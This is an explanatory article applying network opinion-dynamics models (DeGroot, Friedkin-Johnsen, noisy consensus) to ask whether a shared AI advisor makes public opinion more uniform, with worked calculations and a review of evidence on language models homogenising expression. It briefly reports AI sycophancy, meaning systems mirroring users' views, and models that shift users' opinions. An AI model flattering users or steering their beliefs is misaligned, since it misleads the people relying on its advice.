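# Does a shared AI advisor make public opinion more uniform? Network theory and the evidence

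## The question and the models behind it

A shared advisor is a single AI system that a large part of the public consults. The closest example is OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). People ask it medical, legal and financial questions and consult it about decisions in their own lives.

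Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a million residents ask the same AI system whether that is a good idea. Without it, they would have turned to spouses, colleagues and newspapers, and heard many different answers. Does the influence of one shared source make their opinions more alike?

Researchers in the field of opinion dynamics had mathematical tools for this kind of question long before chatbots existed. They model a population as a network of people who influence one another and calculate how their opinions change. In such a network, a shared advisor looks like a hub, a node that influences very many others.

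### Four meanings of homogenisation

The usual term for the feared outcome is homogenisation, a word with at least four meanings. The theory does not settle which one to use. Stern and Livan (2021) note in *The impact of noise and topology on opinion dynamics in social networks* that the field has no universally accepted measure of discord.

Suppose each resident rates the charge from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour), and five residents answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Their average is 5. The spread is the average of their squared distances from 5. The distances are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3, so the spread is 4.

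One meaning of homogenisation is a smaller spread of opinions. Suppose five people hold opinions at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a numerical scale. If they all move halfway towards the average of 5, their opinions become 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. The variance falls from 4 to 1, while the average stays at 5.

Suppose instead that the advisor favors the charge and moves everyone up one point, to 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. The average is now 6, but the spread is still 4 because the distances between people haven't changed. The group began with two people for, two against and one in the middle, and it now has three for, one against and one in the middle. This is an average shift, and a measure of diversity will not detect it.

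People also use the word for a smaller gap between political camps. Suppose the residents at 2 and 4 belong to one party, those at 6 and 8 to another, and the one at 5 to neither. The party averages are 3 and 7, a gap of 4. If the two moderates trade places, the first party holds 2 and 6 and the second holds 4 and 8. The average and spread of all five numbers stay the same, but the gap between the parties halves to 2. Conlon and Schwardmann use a measure of this type when they compare the average choices of two groups that initially lean in opposite directions.

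The last meaning concerns words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who drafts a mild post saying that AI might be useful in education, presses an "Improve my post" button, and gets back a call to revolutionise education for every student. If a million people press that button, their posts will sound alike, whatever they privately think. They therefore track two numbers for each person, the opinion the person holds and the opinion others perceive. In their model people respond to the opinions they perceive, so changes in wording may also change what people think.

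None of the four is bad in itself. Stern and Livan point out that variety of opinion is undesirable when a question has a true answer, such as whether vaccines raise the likelihood of autism. Whether a congestion charge will reduce traffic is a question of that kind, but who should pay is not.

### The DeGroot model

Most of the theory builds on a model simple enough to run by hand. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized it in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to merge their probability estimates. In each round, every person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, usually including their own. A table called the trust matrix lists the weights. The one below is from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), with names added.

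| Weight given by | to Ana | to Ben | to Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to 1. Ana and Cleo never speak, but both talk to Ben.

Let Ana start at 1, Ben at 2 and Cleo at 9. In the first round, Ana and Cleo each move to the midpoint between their own position and Ben's, which puts Ana at 1.5 and Cleo at 5.5. Ben moves to the average of all three, which is 4. In the second round, the same weights move Ana to 2.75, Ben to about 3.67 and Cleo to 4.75. Over the two rounds, the variance falls from about 12.7 to about 0.7.

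If they carry on, all three end up at about 3.71, a little below their original average of 4, because their starting opinions don't count equally. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that Ben's starting opinion has a weight of 3/7 in the outcome and the other two have 2/7 each. Ben's opinion has more weight only because he is in the middle, where everyone hears him, and not because he is wiser or more stubborn than the others.

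Golub and Jackson (2007) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* why the group must agree in the end. Someone with the lowest opinion must be listening to someone higher, and someone with the highest must be listening to someone lower, so the ends of the range keep moving inwards until no range is left. The argument holds however small the weights are, so even a link that carries one per cent of a person's attention is sufficient, given enough time.

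Proskurnikov and Tempo state that a group whose members each give at least some weight to their own opinion will reach full agreement, whatever the starting opinions, if and only if at least one person influences all the others, directly or through a chain. This condition is weaker than requiring everybody to listen to everybody. Without the self-weight, two people who each copy the other would swap opinions forever.

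Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the extreme case of a hub, everyone listens to only one person. Golub and Jackson observe that they then all converge on whatever that person believed at the start.

### Why the model needs noise

Taken literally, the DeGroot model cannot be used to answer the question about the million residents, because it predicts zero long-run spread in opinion for every connected network, with or without a hub. A hub can still change how quickly the residents agree and which opinion they settle on.

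Real communities do not reach consensus like this. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, having found that model after model ended in universal agreement, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that stays split in two. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, quotes the remark and says that sociologists consider forced consensus a serious limitation of DeGroot's model because lasting disagreement is one of the main things they want to explain.

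One solution is to add noise. In Stern and Livan's version, people average as before, and then each opinion gets a random push unrelated to the network, as when Ana reads about a shop that closed or Ben's bus is late again. The pushes average zero, and their variance, σ², measures how big they tend to be. Averaging pulls people together, the pushes drive them apart, and after a while the spread hovers around a level where the two effects balance. That level does depend on the shape of the network, so we can ask whether a hub lowers it.

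### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The other way out is to let people keep something of their own. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, objected to the idea that a person's circumstances set the first opinion and then drop out of the story. In their model those circumstances go on pulling in every round. A shopkeeper who depends on passing cars still depends on them after a friendly talk with a cyclist. The formula for person i is:

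xᵢ(t+1) = s · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) · uᵢ

Here xᵢ(t) is the person's opinion in round t, and the sum is the DeGroot average, with weights wᵢⱼ from the trust matrix. The person's fixed conviction is uᵢ, and their susceptibility to others is s, a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. The model reduces to DeGroot's when s = 1 for everyone, while s = 0 for everyone means that people don't influence each other.

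If Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a susceptibility of one half, and their starting opinions serve as their convictions, their opinions now settle at about 1.6, 2.9 and 7.0. They have moved closer together, but Ana and Cleo remain more than five points apart however long they talk.

Convictions do not guarantee disagreement, though. Friedkin shows that if exactly one person has any lasting attachment to a conviction, and that person's influence reaches everyone, the whole group ends up at that conviction. Lasting disagreement requires at least two people attached to different convictions. An AI system that gives the same advice year after year would act much like the one attached person, so whether its users end up agreeing depends largely on how many of them have lasting convictions of their own.

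According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, unlike most models of opinion, has held up in experiments with small and medium-sized groups. Those experiments don't show whether it would also hold for a million people using a chatbot.

Noise and fixed convictions both sustain disagreement, but fixed convictions keep the same people on the same sides. With noise alone, opinions stay spread out while the people at the extremes change, so an enthusiast may be a doubter a year later. Stern and Livan add noise to both models, and real opinion presumably involves both noise and conviction.

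### Eigenvalues and slow patterns

Some disagreements fade much faster than others, and the theory of hubs depends on this difference. In the plain DeGroot model, the gap between Ana and Cleo was 8 at the start, 4 after one round and 2 after two. The gap halves every round whatever numbers they start with, because each of them averages her number with Ben's, and Ben's contribution cancels out of the difference.

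In this kind of analysis, "Ana against Cleo" is a pattern of disagreement, and the fraction of it that survives one round, 0.5, is its eigenvalue (λ). The trio has one other pattern, Ben against the other two. A sixth of that disagreement survives each round, and the two sides swap positions, so its eigenvalue is −1/6. Any disagreement among the three is a mixture of these two patterns, and each fades at its own rate.

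Suppose two districts of equal size rarely talk to each other. Everyone gives 99% of their weight to people in their own district and 1% to people in the other. On the congestion charge, the suburbs average 3 and the centre averages 7. After one round, the suburbs average 3.04 and the centre 6.96, so the gap has shrunk from 4 to 3.92, or 98% of its original size. Each later round also leaves 98% of the gap before it, which means this pattern of disagreement has an eigenvalue of 0.98. The gap takes about 34 rounds to halve, compared with one round for Ana and Cleo.

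A pattern of disagreement with an eigenvalue near 1 fades slowly. It is typically a difference between groups that have little contact, while disagreements within each group fade quickly. How fast the groups converge depends on the share of attention people give to the other group, and hardly at all on their number of contacts. Golub and Jackson (2008) show this with a simple case in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*. Suppose each person has nine friends of their own type and one of another type. If both numbers double, to eighteen and two, the outside friends still supply only 10% of the influence, so the groups converge no faster. (With two equal groups, the eigenvalue is 0.8 in both cases.) Golub and Jackson compared their predictions with friendship networks from more than eighty high schools and found that convergence was slower in more segregated networks, as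 they expected.

Patterns of disagreement that fade slowly may also shape what politics is about. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who discuss many issues at once and fail to notice when they hear the same information twice. Their opinions on all the issues eventually line up along a single left-right spectrum, because the faster patterns have faded and the same slow-fading division remains on each issue.

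In a noisy network, the slow patterns also account for most of the lasting diversity. A random push that moves Ana's opinion away from Cleo's mostly fades within a few rounds, but one that moves the suburbs' opinions away from the centre's lasts longer, and later pushes add to it. This is the intuition behind Stern and Livan's finding that diversity falls as clusters break down.

### Three views of a shared advisor

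One view applies that finding directly and holds that an advisor that both districts consult gives them a common influence they did not have before, so the slow pattern speeds up and the spread narrows. A second view holds that the advisor leaves opinion divided, or divides it further, because AI systems tend to repeat users' own opinions back to them, which is called mirroring or sycophancy. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% expected AI advice to push people's choices apart, but the experiment found the opposite. A third view holds that the measure to watch is the average rather than the spread, because a system that leans slightly one way acts on everyone at once, like the "invisible neighbor" in the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, and can move the average of a whole population even if people differ as much as before.

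## How separate groups keep opinions diverse in a noisy network

The argument that a shared advisor narrows opinion starts from a formula Stern and Livan derived for the noisy DeGroot model. The formula relates the long-run diversity of opinion to the eigenvalues of the trust matrix, which reflect how a population divides into groups. An example with two people is enough to show where the formula comes from.

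### Deriving the formula

Suppose Ana and Ben talk only to each other. In each round, each gives a weight of 3/4 to their own opinion and 1/4 to the other's. If Ana's opinion is 4 and Ben's is 8, they move to 5 and 7. Each round halves the gap, so the eigenvalue of their disagreement is 0.5.

Then each of them gets a random push with variance σ². The pushes are independent, so together they change the gap by an amount with variance 2σ². Call the long-run variance of the gap V. Halving a number quarters its variance, so averaging leaves V/4, and the new pushes add 2σ². Once the two effects balance,

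V = V/4 + 2σ²

and V is 8σ²/3. Ana and Ben each stand half a gap away from their average, so the spread is a quarter of V, or 2σ²/3.

The same reasoning works for any pattern of disagreement. Each round, a pattern with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction λ² of its variance and the pushes add σ² (in suitable units), so the variance settles at σ²/(1 − λ²).

A population of N people has N such patterns, and Stern and Livan add them up in an appendix. They begin by writing today's opinions as a pile of old pushes:

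x(t) = e(t) + W e(t−1) + W² e(t−2) + …

Here x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions in round t, e(t) is the list of that round's pushes, and W is the trust matrix. That round's pushes count in full. The network has averaged the previous round's pushes once, the pushes from the round before that twice, and so on.

Pushes from different rounds are independent, so their variances add. Summed over the population, the pushes from k rounds ago contribute a variance of σ² times the trace of Wᵏ(Wᵀ)ᵏ. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped.

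The next step needs an assumption, which is that trust is symmetric: Ana gives Ben exactly as much weight as Ben gives Ana. Then W and Wᵀ are the same matrix, the product is W²ᵏ, and its trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, each raised to the power 2k. Over all past rounds, one eigenvalue contributes 1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …, a geometric series that adds up to 1/(1 − λ²). Dividing by N gives the average per person:

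d = (σ²/N) Σᵢ 1/(1 − λᵢ²)

Stern and Livan call d the opinion diversity. For trust that isn't mutual, they derive only an upper bound.

Eigenvalues near 1 dominate the sum because the denominator gets very small:

| Eigenvalue λ | Contribution 1/(1 − λ²) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 0.98 | 25.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 500 |

A disagreement that vanishes after a single round still contributes 1, because every round brings new pushes. The gap between the suburbs and the centre has an eigenvalue of 0.98 and contributes 25 times as much. If the two districts gave each other half as much attention, the eigenvalue would rise to 0.99 and the contribution would double.

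### The drift of the whole population

The sum is undefined as it stands, because one of its terms is 1 divided by 0. That term comes from an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which every trust matrix has because averaging changes nothing when everyone holds the same opinion.

In the example of Ana and Ben, this eigenvalue corresponds to the average of their opinions. Listening to each other doesn't change the average, but the pushes move it a little. Nothing pulls it back, so it wanders without limit. Ana and Ben could both end up far from where they started and still agree, so a shift in their average doesn't imply that they disagree.

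Stern and Livan define diversity as distance from the population's current average, which would exclude the drift, but their formula measures the total variance of opinions, which includes it. To keep the sum finite, they divide every weight by 1 + η, where η is a small constant. This pulls all opinions slightly towards zero in every round and lowers the first eigenvalue to 1/(1 + η).

The result then depends on how small η is. In a network of 100 people, the first eigenvalue alone adds about 0.5σ² to d when η is 0.01, and about 5σ² when η is 0.001. Because η has no social meaning, the level of d has little social meaning. Comparisons between networks of the same size are safer, since the drift adds the same amount to each.

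A cleaner version had existed for years in engineering. Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, were interested in problems such as sharing out tasks among parallel processors, where each processor compares its queue with its neighbours' while new tasks arrive at random. They subtract the current average before measuring anything, and the first eigenvalue drops out:

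spread = (σ²/N) Σᵢ₌₂ᴺ 1/(1 − λᵢ²)

The sum now starts at the second eigenvalue. For Ana and Ben it has one term, 1/(1 − 0.25), so the spread is 2σ²/3, as before. This corrected spread is the relevant measure of whether opinions become more alike.

Every term is at least 1, so the spread can't fall below σ²(N − 1)/N, which is almost σ² for a large population. This minimum remains however thoroughly people mix, because the latest round of pushes always adds to the spread.

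### What engineers know about the same quantity

Control theorists call this quantity network coherence. *Consensus and Coherence in Fractal Networks* (2013) defines it as the long-run variance of each node's deviation from the current average, averaged over all nodes.

The name comes from research on vehicle formations. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) asked whether a long convoy can hold together if each vehicle watches only the vehicles near it. They found that it can't, because the convoy as a whole slowly stretches and contracts even though the distances between neighbouring vehicles stay under control.

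They also analysed a simpler case, much like the DeGroot model, in which each node holds a single number and averages it with its neighbours' numbers. On a ring, the variance per node grows in proportion to the number of nodes. On a two-dimensional grid, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and in three or more dimensions it stays bounded.

Suppose the ring is a very long road where each household talks only to its next-door neighbours. Neighbours would agree closely on the congestion charge, but households a few miles apart could hold quite different opinions, with no sharp division anywhere along the road. The slow patterns here are the gradual differences between distant stretches of road, and they account for most of the spread in opinion.

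So a population doesn't need hostile camps to stay diverse. It is enough that influence has a long way to travel.

### Simulated networks

Stern and Livan first checked their formula against simulations. They generated 900 random networks of 100 people, with 100 networks at each of nine densities from 0.1 to 0.9, where density is the probability that any two people are linked. They ran the noisy DeGroot model 100 times on each network, for 500 rounds each time, and tested whether the final opinions followed a bell curve with variance d. Their benchmark was a bell curve with variance σ², which ignores the network.

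The test rejected the formula's curve for 2% of the networks and the benchmark for 89.7%. The formula did worst on sparse networks. The test rejected its curve for 8% of networks at a density of 0.1 and for none at 0.4 or above.

The simulated people follow the model by construction, so these figures check the algebra but can't show whether real people behave this way. The test also often rejects the benchmark when disagreement is almost exactly what the benchmark predicts. At a density of 0.9, the corrected spread is about 0.99σ², yet the test still rejected the benchmark for 74% of networks. Most of those rejections presumably come from the drift of the average.

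Stern and Livan then looked at three features of networks. Denser networks had slightly less diverse opinions. A 1% increase in density lowered d by 0.03% on average. If that rate holds throughout, a ninefold increase in density, from 0.1 to 0.9, lowers d by only about 6%.

Stern and Livan tested clustering, the tendency of a person's friends to be friends with each other. They used the standard method of placing people in a circle, linking each one to their nearest neighbours, and then rewiring some of the links at random. With the number of links fixed, opinions were more diverse in more clustered networks. The effect was markedly weaker than that of density, and they think it probably reflects the shortage of long-distance links in clustered networks, which makes the paths between people longer.

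The community experiment is the most relevant to political camps. It split the population into two communities and varied π, the probability of a link between two members of the same community. The average number of links per member stayed at half the population size, so the probability of a link between members of different communities was 1 − π. Diversity was lowest when π was about 0.5, where there were effectively no communities, and rose as π moved toward 0 or 1.

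Diversity rises when π is high because people talk mostly to their own community, which keeps its opinions separate. It also rises when π is low, even though people then talk mostly to the opposite community. Both rises come from the eigenvalue for the difference between the two communities, which is about 2π − 1. It is 0.8 when π is 0.9 and −0.8 when π is 0.1. At −0.8 the communities swap positions every round, but the formula squares the eigenvalue, so both values add the same amount to the diversity. Stern and Livan note that real social networks in which people talk mostly to the opposite community are uncommon.

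These results support the claim that breaking down communities reduces diversity, but the effect can be small. With two communities of 50, raising π from 0.5 to 0.9 adds less than 0.02σ² to the spread.

### The news data

The only test on real data concerns news outlets. In *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting*, Stern, Livan and Smith (2020) collected 313,276 articles that 97 outlets published between May and December 2016. They used a computer model to sort the articles into 200 topics, such as Brexit or the doping of Russian athletes, then removed sport, celebrity news and lifestyle by hand, which left 161 topics.

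An outlet's "opinion" on a topic is a daily score based on the number of words expressing excitement minus the number expressing anxiety. The researchers drew a link from one outlet to another if the first outlet's past scores helped predict the second's. This gave them one network of influence per topic, each with 20 to 50 outlets.

The original analysis used the number of outlets, the average distance between them, the density of links and the degree of clustering to explain why outlets differ more in tone on some topics than on others. Sentiment was less diverse in denser networks and more diverse in more clustered ones, which matches the later simulations. Each effect appeared only when the regression included both density and clustering.

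Stern and Livan added d, which they calculated from each network's eigenvalues. The usual measure of a regression's fit is R², the share of the variation between topics that the regression accounts for.

| What the regression includes | R² |
|---|---|
| Opinion diversity d alone | 0.192 |
| Four ordinary statistics | 0.223 |
| All five | 0.250 |

A single number derived from theory does nearly as well as four statistics, which counts in the formula's favor. But adding it to those four raises R² by only 2.7 percentage points. Stern and Livan describe this as a 12% increase, which is correct in relative terms, but three quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

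There are also reasons to doubt what the regression measures. The balance of excited and anxious words measures tone, and two newspapers can use equally anxious language about Brexit for opposite reasons. Stern and colleagues inferred the links from the same scores whose variance they then used the formula to explain. An outlet's score also grows with the number of articles it publishes on a topic, so heavy coverage could both increase the differences between outlets and make links easier to detect, without either causing the other. Stern and Livan could not measure σ² either, and had to assume it was the same for every topic. The links also run one way, but the derivation requires mutual trust.

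The news data are compatible with the theory but are not strong evidence for it. They cover the tone of newspapers over eight months, which is very different from how a million residents form opinions about a congestion charge.

### When people want to be different

So far, the pushes have been the same size whatever a person thinks. Stern and Livan also tried a version in which people dislike being ordinary. The closer someone's opinion is to the population's average, the larger the random pushes they get. A constant, β, sets how quickly the pushes shrink with distance, so when β is high, only people very near the average get large ones. With β at 100, for example, the variance of the pushes falls to 37% of its maximum at a distance of 0.1 and to about 0.01% at 0.3.

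In this version, with a high β, denser networks have more diverse opinions. People in a dense network quickly move to the average, where they receive the largest pushes, and some jump far away before the network draws them back. People in a sparse network approach the average slowly, so they jump less often.

Much of this extra diversity comes from outliers. Stern and Livan followed one person in a very dense network and one in a very sparse network, with β at 100. The mean-square deviations were close, at 0.55 and 0.60, but the median distance from the average was only 0.17 in the dense network, against 0.37 in the sparse one. The person in the dense network was much closer to the average most of the time but made a few large jumps, which add heavily to the spread because it squares distances.

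The reversal also requires people to compare themselves with the average opinion of the whole population, which they might know from opinion polls. When people want to differ only from their own contacts, denser networks again have less diversity.

It is hard to say how many people are like this on road pricing. But the variant shows that the rule that more connection means less diversity follows from assuming indifferent noise and is not a general law of networks.

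### Many small groups or two large camps

A population of 1,000 people in 100 groups of 10, such as families or small workplaces, can illustrate how much diversity separate groups preserve. In each round, everyone gives a weight of 0.98 to the average opinion of their own group, including themselves, and 0.02 to the average opinion of the whole population.

This trust matrix has three distinct eigenvalues: 1, 0.98 and 0. The eigenvalue 1 occurs once and corresponds to the drift of the whole population, which the corrected spread excludes. Differences between groups have the eigenvalue 0.98, because each group moves 2% of the way to the population's average each round. This eigenvalue occurs 99 times, since 100 group averages can differ in 99 independent ways. Differences within a group have the eigenvalue 0, because all ten members adopt the same weighted average and their differences vanish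 in one round. This eigenvalue occurs nine times for each group, or 900 times in all.

The 99 slow patterns contribute 25.25 each, or about 2,500 together, and the 900 fast ones contribute 1 each. Dividing the total of 3,400 by 1,000 people gives a spread of 3.40σ². Almost three quarters of that spread comes from the slow patterns, which make up less than a tenth of all the patterns.

Making the groups less separate greatly reduces the spread of opinions here. If people gave the population's average opinion a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.02, the spread would fall to 1.42σ². At a weight of 0.50, it would be 1.03σ², close to the minimum. An advisor that everyone consults could have a similar effect.

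If the same 1,000 people are divided into two camps of 500, with the same weights, the difference between the camps shrinks just as slowly as before, with an eigenvalue of 0.98, but there is only one such difference. The spread is 1.02σ², and merging the camps completely would reduce it by only about 2%.

Independent pushes cancel out in a large group. When 500 people each receive their own push, some move up and others down, so the camp's average opinion hardly moves. The variance of the change in that average in one round is σ²/500, compared with σ²/10 for a group of ten. The noise therefore creates almost no differences between camps, although the network would preserve them for a long time.

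The slowest pattern therefore doesn't determine the spread by itself, since both populations have the same slowest eigenvalue, 0.98. *Scaling laws for consensus protocols subject to noise* (Jadbabaie and Olshevsky, 2015) makes the same point for noisy networks in general.

Many real networks look more like the two camps than the hundred groups. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior and Sublinear Algorithm for Opinion Disagreement on Noisy Social Networks*, calculated a version of the corrected spread that gives more weight to people with more contacts. With independent noise of variance 1, they obtained values between 1.01 and 1.03 for Facebook networks at nine American universities, 1.30 for a network of political blogs and 3.65 for Google+, where people had about three links each. The structure of the university networks therefore adds at most 3% to the noise. The real figure could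 be higher, because a list of friends doesn't show whose opinions people take seriously. Still, if the pushes are independent, better mixing could remove very little diversity from dense networks like these.

Random pushes don't cancel out when everyone in a camp receives the same one. Suppose each camp has its own newspapers, and in each round their coverage moves all 500 members by the same random amount, with variance τ², independently of the other camp. This adds 2τ² to the variance of the gap between the camps in every round. Since 0.98² of the gap's variance carries over to the next round, it builds up to 2τ²/(1 − 0.9604), or about 50.5τ². Everyone is half a gap from the population's average, so the spread grows by a quarter of this, about 12.6τ².

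Even weak shared shocks matter at that rate. If τ² is a tenth of σ², the spread of the two camps rises from 1.02σ² to about 2.3σ². The same calculation for other group sizes, always with 1,000 people and the same weights, gives the following:

| Division of the population | Spread from independent pushes | Added by shocks shared within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs | 13.10σ² | 25.2τ² |
| 100 groups of 10 | 3.40σ² | 25.0τ² |
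| 10 groups of 100 | 1.22σ² | 22.7τ² |
| 2 camps of 500 | 1.02σ² | 12.6τ² |

The spread of opinions depends almost entirely on group size when pushes are independent, but much less when shocks are shared. With shared shocks, two camps are enough to keep half of the maximum effect. A shock that reaches both camps equally, such as a rise in petrol prices, moves the average opinion without adding to the spread.

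Stern and Livan's basic model has only independent shocks, so its result applies to populations of many small groups. It has little bearing on a public divided into two large political camps, unless each camp as a whole receives its own shocks.

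## The case that a shared advisor narrows opinion

An AI system that everyone consults reaches people who have no contact with one another. A retired couple in the suburbs and a student in the city centre may have no friends, workplace or newspaper in common, but both can ask the same chatbot about the congestion charge. In the noisy DeGroot model, this shared influence makes opinions more alike in any population where disagreements last more than one round.

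### Adding an advisor to the model

Suppose the advisor gives everyone the same answer in each round, and everyone gives that answer a share r of their weight. They take this share evenly from all their other sources, including their own previous opinion. If r is 0.1, every other weight shrinks by a tenth. Opinions then change as follows:

x(t+1) = (1 − r) W x(t) + r a(t) + e(t+1)

As before, x(t) is the list of opinions, W is the trust matrix and e(t+1) is the list of random pushes. The new symbol a(t) is the advisor's answer, a single number that is the same for everyone. The advisor influences people without being influenced by them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly describes an AI model as an external "stubborn agent" that influences its users, although in that paper the model's position changes over time, following the user's past.

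Suppose the five residents at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 don't talk to one another and receive no pushes. If r is 0.1 and the advisor's answer is 9, they move to 2.7, 4.5, 5.4, 6.3 and 8.1. If its answer is 1, they move to 1.9, 3.7, 4.6, 5.5 and 7.3. The average rises in the first case and falls in the second, but the spread falls from 4 to 3.24 in both. The advisor brings opinions closer together even when its answer is more extreme than any of them, because the residents furthest from it move the most.

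The same thing happens in a network. When trust is symmetric, listening to one another leaves the population's average where it was, so the average m(t) changes only because of the advisor and the pushes:

m(t+1) = (1 − r) m(t) + r a(t) + ē(t+1)

Here ē is the average push. Subtracting this line from everyone's opinion gives y(t), the list of people's distances from the average:

y(t+1) = (1 − r) W y(t) + e(t+1) − ē(t+1)

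The advisor's answer cancels out because it adds the same amount to every opinion and to the average. The advisor therefore affects the spread only through the reliance r, whether its answer is sensible or absurd, and even if the answer changes from day to day.

A pattern of disagreement that used to keep a fraction λ of its size each round now keeps (1 − r)λ. The formula for the spread becomes:

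spread = (σ²/N) Σᵢ₌₂ᴺ 1/(1 − (1 − r)²λᵢ²)

Every term is smaller than before unless λ is 0, in which case the pattern already vanished after one round. The result depends on everyone relying on the advisor equally. If some people rely on it more than others, its answer moves them by different amounts and no longer cancels.

Stern and Livan's formula already contains a version of this advisor. Its small constant η has the same effect as adding an advisor that always answers zero, with a reliance of η/(1 + η).

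### How far the spread falls

The table applies the new formula to the two populations of 1,000 people from the previous section. The last column gives the extra spread from shocks that hit a whole camp at once.

| Reliance r | Eigenvalue for differences between groups | Spread, 100 groups of 10 | Spread, 2 camps of 500 | Added by camp-wide shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 3.40σ² | 1.02σ² | 12.6τ² |
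| 0.01 | 0.970 | 2.59σ² | 1.02σ² | 8.5τ² |
| 0.05 | 0.931 | 1.64σ² | 1.01σ² | 3.8τ² |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 1.35σ² | 1.00σ² | 2.3τ² |
| 0.3 | 0.686 | 1.09σ² | 1.00σ² | 0.9τ² |

With 100 small groups, a reliance of 0.1 removes most of the diversity that the network had preserved, and even a reliance of 0.01 removes almost a quarter of the total spread. An advisor can have a large effect with a small share of people's attention if that share is large compared with the attention separate groups give each other. Here the groups hardly listen to each other, so without an advisor the differences between them shrink by only 2% per round. A reliance of 0.01 raises that to almost 3%. A reliance of 0.1 raises it to almost 12%, so a gap between two groups halves in about five and a half rounds, compared with 34 without an advisor.

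This advisor has the same effect on the spread of opinions as a rule that everyone must give a tenth of their weight to the population's average opinion. In this sense, a hub can break down clusters without people forming new ties to each other.

When pushes are independent, two large camps have almost no extra diversity for the advisor to remove, but the advisor has a much larger effect when each camp has its own newspapers. If τ² is a tenth of σ², a reliance of 0.1 lowers the total spread from about 2.3σ² to 1.2σ². The camps still jump apart when their newspapers disagree, but they come back together sooner. If people also gave their camp's newspapers a tenth less attention, each shock would be a tenth smaller, and the shocks would add only 1.8τ² instead of 2.3τ².

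So the argument extends to a polarised public, as long as both camps consult the same advisor and hear the same thing.

### When answers vary at random

AI systems rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Suppose the answer each user gets differs from the advisor's usual one by a random amount with variance v, independent of the answers other users get and of those the same user got before. Users give the answer a weight of r, so the random difference shifts their opinions by only r times its size. This adds r²v to the variance of their pushes, so σ² in the formula becomes σ² + r²v.

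The effect is small because r is squared. If r is 0.1 and v is as large as σ², the noise grows by 1%, and the spread of the 100 groups rises from 1.35σ² to 1.36σ². To cancel the advisor's effect on that population, v would have to be about 150 times σ². With two camps and only independent pushes, v would have to be about twice σ², because the advisor had hardly reduced the spread in that case.

The calculation does not cover answers that lean towards what each user already thinks. People with different views then get systematically different answers, which can keep their views from converging.

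### Uniform language, perspectives and reasoning

The model assumes that people hear the same answer and let it influence them. Many researchers who worry about homogenisation think both are already happening. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026) that widely used language models make people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike.

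The argument starts with how language models are trained. A model learns to predict the next piece of text, so it picks up common patterns more readily than rare ones. Developers then train it on human ratings of its answers, which tends to make those answers even less varied. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, and the text the models produce enters public discussion and the training data of later models.

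Schools, books and search engines also spread uniform ideas, but Sourati and colleagues argue that readers of a book have to work out for themselves how to apply its ideas, and adapt them in the process. A language model can do that work for them. For example, a resident who asks a chatbot about congestion charges can adopt a finished judgement instead of reading three articles and weighing them up.

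When language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to predict an author's political affiliation, personality, gender or age from them. College admission essays written entirely by models also closely resembled one another, even when researchers told the models to write as different people. These findings are about wording, so they don't show that people who use the models have changed their minds.

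Much of the evidence about perspective concerns the models, not their users. In one study, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, questionnaires about values 1,000 times, using a setting meant to maximise variety. Its answers varied much less than those of people from different cultures and were closest to those of people in rich Western countries. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* reports that a related review, led by the psychologist Yalda Daryani, found that models often give American or European examples even when users write in other languages. If newer models do the same, they could be a common influence on language communities that otherwise have little contact.

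The main evidence about belief comes from an experiment in which participants wrote about social media with the help of a language model that researchers had set up to favour or criticise it. Participants tended to adopt the model's stance in their writing, and their own opinions moved in the same direction in a later survey. This is good evidence that a model can change what people think as well as what they write. However, the experiment found a shift in average opinion, which does not show that opinions became less varied.

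For reasoning, Sourati and colleagues cite experiments on creative tasks. Participants who used ChatGPT came up with more ideas, and more detailed ones, but their ideas were more similar to those of other participants. These experiments measured ideas for a task rather than convictions. In another experiment, people who wrote with a language model remembered less of their text and felt less ownership of it. This might even limit the effect on belief, since people may not absorb arguments they barely remember.

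Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that no long-term studies have examined how reliance on language models changes reasoning. They also accept that some standardisation is useful, for example because it makes coordination easier. Their evidence is strong for wording, reasonable for ideas and limited for belief.

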